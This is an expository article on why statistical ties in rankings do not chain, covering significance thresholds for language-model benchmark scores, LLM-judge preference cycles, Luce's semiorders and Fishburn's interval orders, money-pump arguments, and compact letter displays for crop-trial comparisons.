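# Why statistical ties do not chain: non-transitive ties in rankings and how ranking methods handle them

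## How two ties and a clear difference can occur together

A ranking orders competitors from best to worst, whether they are athletes, varieties of wheat, scientific journals or computer programs. The order usually comes from a score measured with some error, so a small gap between two scores may reflect luck more than merit. Many rankings therefore call two competitors tied unless their scores differ by more than some threshold. A tie in this sense means that, under a stated rule, the data do not show that the two differ.

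A can be statistically tied with B, and B with C, while A is clearly better than C. Anyone who turns these results into a list of ranks has to disregard at least one of them.

### Relations and rankings

A relation between two things, such as "taller than", is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Exactly as tall as" is also transitive, but "lives within a mile of" is not. If three houses stand along a straight road at intervals of 0.8 miles, each is within a mile of the next, but the outer two are 1.6 miles apart.

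Mathematicians call an ordinary ranking with shared places a weak order. In the 2007 Maryland Hunt Cup, a steeplechase, for example, The Bruce won and Bug River and Lear Charm tied for second. Ties in a weak order are always transitive, just as being exactly the same height is: if X shares a place with Y, and Y with Z, then X shares a place with Z. When ties come from a threshold, X can tie with Y, and Y with Z, while X and Z clearly differ, as with the houses on the road.

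### Standard errors, intervals and tests

Suppose a language model answers 1,600 questions and gets 80 per cent of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool. The model's true score is the share of the whole pool that it would get right, and 80 per cent is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of 1,600 questions to another. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,600) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

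A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 78.04 to 81.96. If one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 per cent of them would contain the true score.

A significance test of two models assumes that their true scores are the same and gives the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In a 5 per cent test, the analyst calls the difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. As *On variation and uncertainty* explains, this happens when the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two scores excludes zero.

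### Three models and two rules

If three models, A, B and C, score 84, 82 and 80 per cent on separate samples of about 1,600 questions each, the formula gives standard errors of 0.92, 0.96 and 1.00 points, which all round to 1 point.

Under one rule, two scores are tied if their difference is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of 2.77 points.

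Under another rule, popular because people can apply it to a chart by eye, two models are tied when their 95 per cent intervals overlap. Each interval extends 1.96 points on either side of the score, so two intervals are separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.92 points. The intervals are 82.04 to 85.96 for A, 80.04 to 83.96 for B and 78.04 to 81.96 for C. B's interval overlaps both of the others, but A's starts 0.08 of a point above the top of C's.

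| Pair | Gap in points | 5 per cent test (threshold 2.77) | Overlapping intervals (threshold 3.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | tie | tie |
| B and C | 2 | tie | tie |
| A and C | 4 | A significantly better | A significantly better |

The overlap rule is the stricter of the two because it allows for chance having pushed both scores as far as it plausibly could in opposite directions, which rarely happens with separate samples. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, points out that a difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if the two 95 per cent intervals do not overlap, but may still be significant if they do. In the running example, a gap of 3 points would be significant even though the intervals overlap. The belief that overlap rules out a significant difference is common enough that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology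 and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists it among false readings. People who want to judge by overlap can use narrower intervals. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 84 per cent intervals came closest to reproducing a 5 per cent test.

Two gaps can each fall short of any threshold above zero and together exceed it, so lowering the threshold with a different rule or more data does not make ties chain in general. If all three models answer the same questions, the analyst can compare them question by question, which usually lowers the threshold because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. By Miller's formula for this paired comparison, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' question scores would lower the threshold in the example from 2.77 to 1.96 points. Doubling the separate samples to 3,200 questions each would do the same. Either change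 would separate 84 from 82 and 82 from 80, but three models at 84, 82.5 and 81 would still produce two ties and a clear difference, with two gaps of 1.5 points and one of 3.

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard ranks AI coding agents by how many of 500 real problems from public software projects they fix. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, ran paired tests on its thirty highest-scoring entries and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs of neighbours, so a chain of ties connects first place with thirtieth. Yet 194 of all 435 pairs did differ significantly, including the first- and ninth-place entries. With so many tests, some of the 194 will be false alarms, but 41 remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

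### Why no ranking fits all the verdicts

In *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data*, Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi (2024) describe the conflict as one between two demands most people would make of a ranking: tied competitors should get the same rank, and competitors that differ should get different ranks.

No ranking of A, B and C can meet both demands. A ties with B and B ties with C, so by the first demand A and B must share a rank, and so must B and C. Sharing a rank is transitive, so A and C must also share a rank. But A is significantly better than C, so by the second demand their ranks must differ.

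Leaving aside rankings that put a lower score above a higher one, there are four ways to rank the three models:

- All three share first place. This overrules the verdict that A is better than C.
- A is first, and B and C share the next place. This overrules the tie between A and B.
- A and B share first place, and C comes behind. This overrules the tie between B and C.
- Each has its own place. This overrules both ties.

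B ties with both of its neighbours, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer the second option to the third. Sankaran and colleagues accept the first three options as reasonable in an example of program running times with the same pattern of verdicts. Methods that assign ranks despite this pattern differ in which verdict they discard.

Sometimes ties do chain, and the conflict disappears. If B had scored 83 instead of 82, the 5 per cent test would tie it with A and separate both from C. Those verdicts form a weak order, so exactly one ranking fits them all. The overlap rule, however, would still tie B with C, which is three points lower, so the conflict would remain. Whether a consistent ranking exists can therefore depend on the rule for ties as well as on the scores.

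### A tie is not a finding of equality

The three verdicts would contradict each other if a tie meant that two models had the same true score. Equality is transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C and cannot be better than C.

But neither rule establishes equality. Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023), in *REACT to NHST*, count the confusion between accepting a hypothesis and failing to reject it among the main problems with how researchers use significance tests. A test may fail to reject equality because the two competitors are equal, or because the sample was too small to reveal the difference. In the running example, the second explanation is quite likely. If the true scores are 84, 82 and 80, the 5 per cent test with samples of this size would miss the difference between A and B about 71 per cent of the time and detect the difference between A and C about 81 per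 cent of the time. Two ties and a clear difference are therefore an unsurprising result for three evenly spaced models.

If A and C truly differ, B cannot be equal to both, so it must differ from at least one of them despite being statistically tied with each. The data are not enough to determine which. B may be as good as A, only as good as C, or somewhere in between, in which case it differs from both.

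To show that two competitors are equivalent, and not just that no difference was found, an analyst needs a test that can conclude equivalence. Izbicki and colleagues propose one with three outcomes. The analyst chooses the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then computes a confidence interval for the difference between the two competitors. If the whole interval lies within that margin, the two are practically equivalent. If it lies wholly outside, they differ. Otherwise the comparison is undecided. With a margin of 1 point, the simplest form of the procedure leaves A against B undecided, since the interval for their difference runs from −0.77 to 4.77. B against C is also undecided. For A against C the interval runs from 1.23 to 6.77, so these two differ. The three results are consistent because an undecided comparison does not imply that the competitors are equivalent.

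This makes the verdicts clearer, but they still do not chain, because practical equivalence has its own threshold. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the samples are so large that measurement error hardly matters. If A, B and C have true scores of 84, 82 and 80, then A is practically equivalent to B, and B to C, but A is not practically equivalent to C. The verdicts fail to chain because there is a threshold, and statistical error is only one reason for having one. The mathematics of semiorders and interval orders applies whatever the reason for the threshold.

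### Cycles are a different problem

People also use "non-transitive" for a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the running example, "significantly better" is transitive. If A leads B and B leads C, each by more than the threshold, then A leads C by more than twice the threshold. Only the ties are non-transitive, so listing the models by score never places a model above one that is significantly better. In a cycle, every order of the three competitors places one above another that beat it.

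Cycles can occur only when the comparisons do not all come from one score per competitor. Majority votes are the classic source. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on formal logic questions by majority vote across accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each measure ranks the three models without a cycle, but the majority results form one.

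AI systems that judge which of two answers to an instruction is better can also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 models. When it judged each pair of answers once, with the two answers in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The position of an answer had been influencing the judge. When the researchers had it judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the results, no cycle remained among the models' overall results.

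Published rates of non-transitivity often count both cycles and ties that do not chain. Xu and colleagues compared four trios of models and found non-transitive verdicts on 3.98 to 8.45 per cent of individual instructions. But they treated near-even preferences as ties, and their count included cases with two ties and a clear preference. Without that rule, the rates were 0.25 to 2.86 per cent.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cycles from ties that do not chain, and traces most of the inconsistency in AI judges to ties. It treats both patterns as defects and uses the judge's own probabilities to break ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this cut the share of inconsistent groups of answers from 15.22 to 4.40 per cent. Agreement with human-checked verdicts also improved, but the measure of agreement counts every tie as an error when the reference verdict names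 a winner, which favours a method that breaks ties. It is fair to call a cycle a defect, but ties that do not chain are a defect only if the judge's tie was meant to indicate that the two answers are equally good.

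## Cups of coffee: the mathematics of ties that do not chain

Economists came across ties that do not chain when they studied preferences. A person who prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them, and the standard theory assumes that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption and worked out what kind of order remains. The results also hold for test scores, because "beats" can mean "is significantly better than" as well as "is preferred to", and a tie is any comparison that neither side wins.

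### The 401 cups

Luce's example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, begins with someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 has five cubes. Luce takes it as evident that the drinker will be indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, these 400 ties would make the drinker indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but the experimenter chose someone who prefers cup 0.

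The economist W. E. Armstrong had made the basic point in 1939. Aggio's (2025) history of the idea, *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*, traces it to Armstrong's training in psychology at Cambridge. Psychologists had found that people cannot tell two stimuli apart unless they differ by at least a "just noticeable difference". Armstrong argued that the same holds for economic choices, so a person may be indifferent between each option in a chain and the next but still clearly prefer one end to the other. His main target was the theory of John Hicks and Roy Allen, which describes consumers' preferences with indifference curves. Each curve joins combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally. If indifference does not chain, a consumer may clearly prefer one combination on a curve to another.

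Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory* that psychologists came to define a just noticeable difference statistically, as the increase that people detect with some chosen probability. Aggio notes that Armstrong treated it as fixed. Significance tests involve a similar simplification. The chance of detecting a true difference rises smoothly with its size, but the threshold classifies each observed difference as either significant or not.

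### Semiorders

Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. Each competitor has a score, and one beats another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the coffee drinker notices only differences of more than one cube, or 100 steps. Cup 0 then beats cups 101 to 400 and ties with cups 1 to 100. The running example is also a semiorder, with scores of 84, 82 and 80 and a threshold of 2.77 points.

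It is possible to describe a semiorder without mentioning scores. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's axioms to three:

- No competitor beats itself.
- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then any other competitor D either loses to A or beats C.

Any order that comes from scores and a single threshold satisfies all three axioms. For the second, whichever of A and C has the higher score is more than one threshold above both B and D, so it beats both. For the third, A leads C by more than two thresholds, so D cannot be within one threshold of both.

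The first two axioms make "beats" transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then by the second axiom either A beats C or B beats B. No competitor beats itself, so A beats C.

The second and third axioms each rule out one pattern among four competitors. Both patterns can be drawn as diagrams in which each competitor is a point and a line runs from each winner down to its loser. One forbidden diagram has two separate vertical lines, with A above B on one and C above D on the other. A beats B and C beats D, but A and B both tie with C and D. The other has A, B and C on one vertical line and D alone beside it, because A beats B, B beats C, and D ties with all three.

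Scott and Suppes proved that the axioms are also sufficient. For any finite set of verdicts that satisfies them, there are scores such that one competitor beats another exactly when its score is more than 1 higher. The threshold of 1 is only a choice of unit. An analyst with a table of wins and ties but no scores can therefore use the axioms to check whether a single threshold could have produced the table.

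The threshold can vary along the original scale. Under Weber's law, which is approximate, the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. A drinker who notices an extra fifth of a cube in a cup with one cube would need a whole extra cube in a cup with five. Measuring sugar on a logarithmic scale makes the threshold constant again. More generally, the verdicts form a semiorder as long as raising the winner's score or lowering the loser's never undoes a win. The 5 per cent test meets this condition for models that answer separate samples of questions of equal size. Their standard errors differ slightly, but only because their scores do.

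### The order hidden in the verdicts

In a semiorder, comparisons with a third competitor can show which of two tied competitors has the higher score. If A beats C and B ties with C, then A is more than a threshold above C and B is not, so A's score is higher than B's. Likewise, if A beats C and B ties with A, then C is more than a threshold below A and B is not, so B's score is higher than C's. In the running example, A beats C and B ties with both, so we can rank A first, B second and C third from the verdicts alone.

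The coffee drinker can use the same method. Cups 0 and 1 taste alike, but cup 0 beats cup 101 and cup 1 only ties with it, so cup 0 must be less sweet than cup 1.

Scott and Suppes built their proof on this hidden order. They rank X at least as high as Y if everything that beats X also beats Y, and X beats everything that Y beats. For a semiorder, this gives a weak order of the competitors. Two competitors share a place only if they have the same verdict against every competitor.

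The proof then assigns numbers from the bottom up, treating competitors that share a place as one. The lowest gets 0. A competitor i places above it gets i/(i + 1) if it ties with the lowest. If it beats the lowest but ties with others below it, let p be the number of the lowest competitor it ties with, and q the number of the competitor just below that one, which it beats. Its own number is then

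1 + (i × p + q)/(i + 1).

The fraction is a weighted average of p and q, so it lies between them. This puts the new number more than 1 above q, which counts as a win, and less than 1 above p, which counts as a tie. A competitor that beats everything below it gets a number more than 1 above the previous one. In the running example, C gets 0, B gets 1/2 and A gets 1 + (2 × 1/2 + 0)/3 = 4/3. Only A and C differ by more than 1, which matches the verdicts.

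The verdicts also give some information about distances. Any numbers in the right sequence can represent a weak order, so 100, 2 and 1 work as well as 3, 2 and 1. In a semiorder, each tie limits a gap to at most one threshold, and each win requires a gap larger than that. Gilboa and Lapson, in *Aggregation of Semi-Orders*, point out that these limits make the scores almost unique, and argue that a weak order is therefore not a good approximation to a semiorder. The scores of three competitors can still vary widely, but those of a long chain of closely spaced options, such as Luce's cups, can vary much less.

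For the coffee, the hidden order is the true order of sweetness, provided that the drinker notices every difference above the threshold and none below it. For test scores, it is only the order of the estimates. The verdicts imply that A's estimated score is above B's, which a list of the scores would also show, but not that A's true score is higher. If A and B had the same true score, luck alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more about 16 per cent of the time. Bringing in C does not help, because C's answers to a separate sample of questions carry no information about whether A or B is better.

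### Intervals of different lengths

Peter Fishburn extended Luce's work by allowing the threshold to vary from one competitor to another. In *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (1970), he studied what are now called interval orders. Each competitor has an interval, and one beats another only if its interval lies wholly above the other's. A semiorder is the special case in which all the intervals have the same length.

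Interval orders allow one of the two patterns that semiorders forbid, a chain of three with a fourth competitor tied to all of them. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 per cent on 1,600 questions each. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 88.5 to 91.5, 78.0 to 82.0 and 67.8 to 72.2, so each model beats the next. A fourth model has answered only 50 questions, 40 of them correctly, so its interval runs from about 68.9 to 91.1 and overlaps the other three. No single threshold could produce these verdicts, but they are reasonable because there is too little data to place the fourth model.

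The pattern of two separate pairs remains impossible. If A's interval lies above B's and C's lies above D's, then whichever of A and C has the higher starting point beats both B and D, because its interval starts above the top of both of theirs.

The overlap rule for confidence intervals produces an interval order by definition. The kind of order that pairwise significance tests produce is less obvious, because the threshold depends on both competitors in a pair.

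### Why "significantly better" is transitive

With a single threshold, wins always chain. This is less obvious when each pair has its own threshold, because the threshold for A and C might be much larger than the other two. But the standard error of a difference obeys the triangle inequality, so its value for A and C is never more than its value for A and B plus its value for B and C. This is because the error in the gap between A and C is the sum of the errors in the two smaller gaps, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. This holds even when the scores are correlated, as they are when all the models answer the same questions.

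Write s(A, B) for the standard error of the difference between A and B, and suppose that the test uses the same critical value, such as 1.96, for every pair. If A and B are both winners in the chain, then

- A − B is more than 1.96 × s(A, B), and
- B − C is more than 1.96 × s(B, C).

Adding the two inequalities gives A − C > 1.96 × (s(A, B) + s(B, C)) ≥ 1.96 × s(A, C), so A is significantly better than C.

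*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies the same structure in theories of choice, where the probability of choosing one option over another depends on their difference in value divided by a distance between them. It shows that choice probabilities fit such a model exactly when they are "moderately transitive". For example, if people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, they must choose A over C more than 60 per cent of the time. The counterpart for significance tests is that if A leads B by 2.5 standard errors and B leads C by 3, then A leads C by at least 2.5.

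The argument requires one critical value and one set of scores for all pairs, so it does not apply if an analyst compares each pair of models on different questions.

### When precision is unequal

Pairwise tests with a common critical value thus always give a partial order, in which "beats" is transitive and some pairs may be unordered. But they do not always give an interval order. For example, four competitors might have scores of 1.45 for c, 0.1 for a, 0 for b and −1.35 for d. The estimates are independent, with standard errors of 1 for c and d and close to 0 for a and b, perhaps because an evaluator has tested a and b on a vast number of questions.

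| Pair | Gap | Threshold at 5 per cent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.10 | close to 0 | a beats b |
| c and d | 2.80 | 2.77 | c beats d |
| c and a | 1.35 | 1.96 | tie |
| c and b | 1.45 | 1.96 | tie |
| a and d | 1.45 | 1.96 | tie |
| b and d | 1.35 | 1.96 | tie |

This is the pattern of two separate pairs, which no set of intervals can reproduce, so a chart with one error bar per competitor cannot show all six verdicts by overlap alone. The usual 95 per cent intervals are −0.51 to 3.41 for c and −3.31 to 0.61 for d, which overlap even though the difference is significant. Shortening both bars equally until they no longer overlap would also separate c from b and a from d, which are ties. The letter displays common in crop trials can show all six verdicts.

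The method for finding the hidden order also fails here. It puts a above c because a beats b and b ties with c. It also puts c above a because c beats d and d ties with a. In fact, c has the higher score. The method is valid only when the same threshold applies to everyone.

Correlation can cause the same problem even when all the competitors' scores are equally precise. Suppose two developers each enter a model that scores 81 per cent and a slightly improved version that scores 82 per cent. All four models answer the same questions, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. If the question scores of each developer's two models have a correlation of 0.92, the threshold between them is 0.78 points, so each improved version beats its predecessor. If the question scores of models from different developers are uncorrelated, the threshold is 2.77 points, so every comparison across developers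 is a tie.

People judging by eye also find similar things easier to compare. In an experiment described by He and Natenzon, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent over the one with a different shape. If a rectangle counted as "noticeably larger" only when people chose correctly at least 75 per cent of the time, the large rectangle would beat the one with a similar shape and tie with the other. The method for finding the hidden order would then rank the rectangle with the different shape above the similar one, although their areas were equal.

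Every weak order is a semiorder, every semiorder is an interval order, and every interval order is a partial order. The last column of the table gives the number of patterns of wins and ties that four competitors can form, ignoring which competitor is which.

| Order | Rule that produces it | Pattern it excludes, besides failures of "beats" to be transitive | Patterns for four competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
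| Weak order | any difference in score is a win | A beats C while B ties with both | 8 |
| Semiorder | one threshold for all | two separate pairs; a chain of three with a fourth tied to all | 14 |
| Interval order | an interval for each competitor | two separate pairs | 15 |
| Partial order | any rule under which "beats" is transitive and nothing beats itself | none | 16 |

With three competitors, the pattern in the running example is the only partial order that is not a weak order. Semiorders, interval orders and partial orders differ only when there are at least four competitors.

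### Swapping between tied options

Someone who treats ties that do not chain as permission to swap can lose money. Suppose the coffee drinker holds cup 0 and will swap it for any tied cup if paid one cent. A dealer offers cup 1 and a cent, then cup 2 and another cent, and continues up to cup 400. The drinker now has cup 400 and four dollars. If the drinker finds five cubes so unpleasant that returning to cup 0 is worth five dollars, the dealer can sell it back at that price. The drinker then has the original cup and one dollar less than at the start, and the same trades can be repeated.

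Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines the standard version, which is aimed at people whose preferences form a cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays ten cents for each exchange. The coffee drinker's preferences contain no cycle, but the rule for accepting swaps creates one by treating every tie as a preference for the next cup plus a cent.

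The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A person carries a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, where each step up adds a negligible amount of pain. Each week the person may move up one setting for $10,000, but can never move down. Every step looks worth taking, yet the person may reach a level of pain at which they would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

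One reply is that a drinker can fail to notice a difference without being indifferent to it. If the drinker loses five dollars' worth of enjoyment in going from one cube to five, the average loss per step is 1.25 cents, so accepting one cent per step is a bad bargain. The drinker can know about this loss without tasting it at any single step. Cups 0 and 1 taste the same only when the drinker compares them with each other, and comparing each with cup 101 tells them apart. This answers a possible defence of Luce, that two cups that taste the same are equally good because only the taste matters in a cup of coffee.

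In *Intransitive indifference*, the philosophers Lehrer and Wagner (1985) discuss this as "the semi-order problem". They cite work by Harry Frankfurt and Richard Jeffrey on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. These matter here because a drinker who cannot taste a hundredth of a cube may still want to prefer the less sweet of any two cups, knowing that small steps add up. The hidden order provides a ranking that fits this wish, in which neighbouring cups need not tie.

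The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more general objection to non-transitive preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared "preferred to" with "longer than" and argued that a relation that is not transitive would not deserve the name. His argument counts against cycles but not against semiorders, in which "preferred to" is transitive and only indifference is not.

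The case for refusing free swaps is stronger with test scores than with coffee, because a statistical tie is not a claim that two competitors are equally good. Suppose a company uses model A from the running example, B is cheaper than A, and C is cheaper still. If the company switches whenever a cheaper model is tied with its current one, it moves from A to B and then from B to C, and ends up with a model significantly worse than A.

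The company could avoid this by comparing every candidate with A instead of with its current model, and it would then stop at B. But a company that started with B would accept C under the same rule, so the outcome would depend on the starting point. Either company would do better to weigh the saving against the estimated loss in quality. Switching from A to B lowers quality by an estimated 2 points, and so does switching from B to C, for a total of 4, even though neither 2-point difference is significant.

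## Crop trials and classifier comparisons: overlapping letters and bars

Agricultural researchers often compare many treatments, such as varieties of wheat or rates of fertiliser. They try each one on several plots, average the results and compare every pair of averages. The usual summary sorts the treatments into groups that may overlap, so a treatment that ties with two others can share a group with each of them even when those two differ. Computer scientists draw similar groups when they compare classifiers, programs that assign cases to categories such as spam and ordinary email.

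### Tukey's test for all pairs

*Compact Letter Display (CLD)* (Schmidt, 2023) uses an example dataset of plant weights that comes with the statistics software R. The dataset covers 30 plants, ten grown as a control and ten under each of two treatments. The average weight is 5.03 for the control, 4.66 for treatment 1 and 5.53 for treatment 2.

Comparing every pair takes three tests for three groups, but 120 for 16 groups. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a study with 120 tests will probably contain some. The statistician John Tukey's test for all pairs sets a higher threshold, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole study to 5 per cent.

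The threshold is based on the range of the averages, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest. Even if all the treatments are equal, chance will produce some gap, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be. The threshold is set so that this gap would exceed it only 5 per cent of the time. No other gap can be larger, so the chance that any pair exceeds the threshold is also 5 per cent. For three groups of ten plants, the threshold is 3.51 times the standard error of an average, which is 0.197, giving 0.691. A test that made no allowance for the number of pairs would have a threshold of 0.572.

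| Pair | Gap | Tukey's p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 2 and control | 0.494 | 0.198 | tie |
| Control and treatment 1 | 0.371 | 0.391 | tie |
| Treatment 2 and treatment 1 | 0.865 | 0.012 | treatment 2 significantly heavier |

These are the verdicts of the running example again, with the control in the place of model B.

Tukey's threshold rises with the number of competitors. For models A, B and C, which score 84, 82 and 80 per cent, each with a standard error of 1 point, the threshold is 3.31 points, so A is still significantly better than C. If the comparison included ten equally precise models, the threshold would be 4.47 points, and A and C would be tied with the same scores.

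### Letter displays

Researchers usually print such results with letters beside the averages:

| Group | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 4.7 a |
| Control | 5.0 ab |
| Treatment 2 | 5.5 b |

Two averages are tied if they share a letter and differ significantly if they do not. Each letter marks a group in which every pair is tied, and the control belongs to both groups. The letters preserve the results of all three comparisons but do not give the control a rank.

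With three treatments anyone can work out the letters by hand. In 2004 the agricultural statistician Hans-Peter Piepho published an algorithm that finds them for any table of verdicts. Graves, Piepho and Selzer (2024), in *Letter summary of similarities and differences*, provide a version of it as R code:

1. Put all the treatments in one group.
2. Take a pair that differs significantly. Replace each group that contains both treatments with two copies, one without the first treatment and one without the second.
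3. Delete any group whose members all belong to another group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other significant pair, then give each remaining group a letter.

Suppose we add a fourth model, D, to the running example, with a score of 76 per cent. Tukey's threshold for four models is 3.63 points, so A ties with B, B ties with C, and the other four pairs differ.

| Significant pair | Groups after the split | Deleted |
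|---|---|---|
| (start) | ABCD | |
| A and C | BCD, ABD | |
| A and D | BCD, BD, AB | BD, which lies within BCD |
| B and D | CD, BC, AB | |
| C and D | D, C, BC, AB | C, which lies within BC |

The groups AB, BC and D remain, so A gets the letter a, B gets ab, C gets b and D gets c. Each split keeps every tied pair together in at least one copy, because only the significant pair is separated in both. Deleting a group contained in a larger one loses no ties, since the larger group includes them all.

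### Patterns that underlines cannot show

Older textbooks listed the averages in order and drew lines under groups of tied treatments. For the plants, one line would run from treatment 1 to the control and another from the control to treatment 2. This method works whenever one threshold applies to every pair.

It fails for the four competitors in the previous section whose scores had very unequal precision. In order of score they were c, a, b and d. Competitor a beat b and c beat d, while the other four pairs were ties. A line joining c and b, which are tied, would pass under a and wrongly show a and b as tied. Piepho's algorithm produces the groups ca, cb, ad and bd. If we label these groups 1 to 4, instead of using letters that could be confused with the names, c gets 12, a gets 13, b gets 24 and d gets 34. The only pairs with no number in common are a and b, and c and d.

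Rearranging the row would not help. Whichever competitor came first would tie with two others that differ from each other, and a line to the farther one would pass under the nearer, wrongly marking those two as tied. The same problem arises when one treatment ties with three others that all differ from one another, because at least two of the three must lie on the same side of it. In general, underlines can show a set of ties only if a single threshold could have produced it. Letters have no such limit, because each tied pair can always have its own letter.

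*Compact Letter Displays* (Ford 2024) gives an example from an experiment on pigs with 12 diets, which combine three sources of protein with four percentages. The diet with 12 per cent protein from fish has a mean outcome of 29.7. It differs significantly from the diet with 12 per cent from soy (39.1) but ties with the diet with 15 per cent from soy (41.1), even though the second gap is larger. This happens because the statistical model compares two diets more precisely when they have the same percentage of protein. The display uses nine letters for the 12 diets.

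Such cases were awkward before Piepho's algorithm. *Buchstabendarstellung für alle paarweisen multiplen Vergleiche* (2002), the abstract of a talk on two algorithms for letter displays, reports that software offered letters mainly for balanced data with a single error variance. Users with other data got a long list of p-values and often gave up on comparing the treatments.

Letters become unwieldy as treatments multiply. Gramm, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Compact Letter Displays*, whose team includes Piepho, studied how few letters a display can use. Their analysis represents the verdicts as a tie graph, a drawing with one point per treatment and a line between every two that are tied. Each letter marks a set of points that all have lines to one another, and together the sets must cover every line. Finding the smallest number of such sets is a known hard problem, with no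 known method that is guaranteed to be quick in every large case. The three crop trials that the team tested were still manageable:

| Trial | Varieties | Tied pairs | Fewest letters possible | Letters from Piepho's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triticale | 17 | 86 of 136 | 5 | 5 |
| Rapeseed | 74 | 1,758 of 2,701 | 25 | 29 |
| Wheat | 124 | 4,847 of 7,626 | 49 | 56 |

Even the best display of the wheat trial needs 49 letters, which few readers could follow. Schmidt (2026), in *A5. Compact Letter Display (CLD)*, suggests using letters for up to about ten treatments.

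### Lenth's objection

Russell Lenth maintains emmeans, the R package that Schmidt and Ford use to produce their letters. Schmidt reports that Lenth has called providing the letters "one of my biggest regrets in developing this package". Lenth's main objection is that a shared letter suggests two treatments are the same, when the test has only failed to find a difference between them.

emmeans' *Re-engineering CLDs*, a guide to the package, illustrates the danger with simulated data on seven treatments, whose true means are therefore known. Treatments B, D, E, F and G all share a symbol. Their true means are 15 for B, D and E, 16 for G and 17 for F, which has only two observations. Treatments A and G, on the other hand, both have a true mean of 16 but share no symbol, so the test has raised a false alarm.

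In a 2018 article that Schmidt summarises, Piepho replies that one sentence in the caption can explain the letters. It should say that averages sharing no letter differ significantly, rather than that averages with the same letter are equal. This answers the objection for people who read captions carefully.

A caption is less help with Lenth's other complaint, that letters treat p-values of 0.051 and 0.987 alike. Researchers can avoid this problem by printing each difference with its confidence interval. With Tukey's adjustment for comparing three pairs, the interval for treatment 2 minus the control runs from −0.20 to 1.19. The true difference could therefore be larger than the observed 0.865 between treatments 2 and 1, even though the letters show treatment 2 and the control as tied.

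The guide also offers two displays in which a shared symbol does mark a finding. In one, treatments share a symbol only if they differ significantly. This reverses the usual meaning, so treatments that share a symbol tend to be far apart in the table. In the other, treatments share a symbol only if a test has shown that they are nearly the same.

### Proven equivalence does not chain either

An equivalence test, like the three-outcome test of Izbicki and colleagues, checks whether a confidence interval for the difference lies within a chosen margin of zero. The usual procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to show that the difference is above minus the margin and the other that it is below the margin. This amounts to using a 90 per cent interval.

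In the simulated data the margin is 1. Treatments B, E and D average 14.6, 15.0 and 15.3. The upper ends of the 90 per cent intervals for the gaps are roughly 0.9 for B and E, 0.8 for E and D, and 1.3 for B and D. Only the last exceeds the margin, so the test shows that B is equivalent to E and E to D, but not that B is equivalent to D. The display gives B the symbol 1, E both 1 and 2, and D the symbol 2, the same overlap as in the plant weights.

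B, D and E have identical true means, so with more data the test would probably have shown all three pairs to be equivalent. More data would not help if the two smaller true gaps were within the margin and the largest was outside it, as with the three models and a margin of 3 points.

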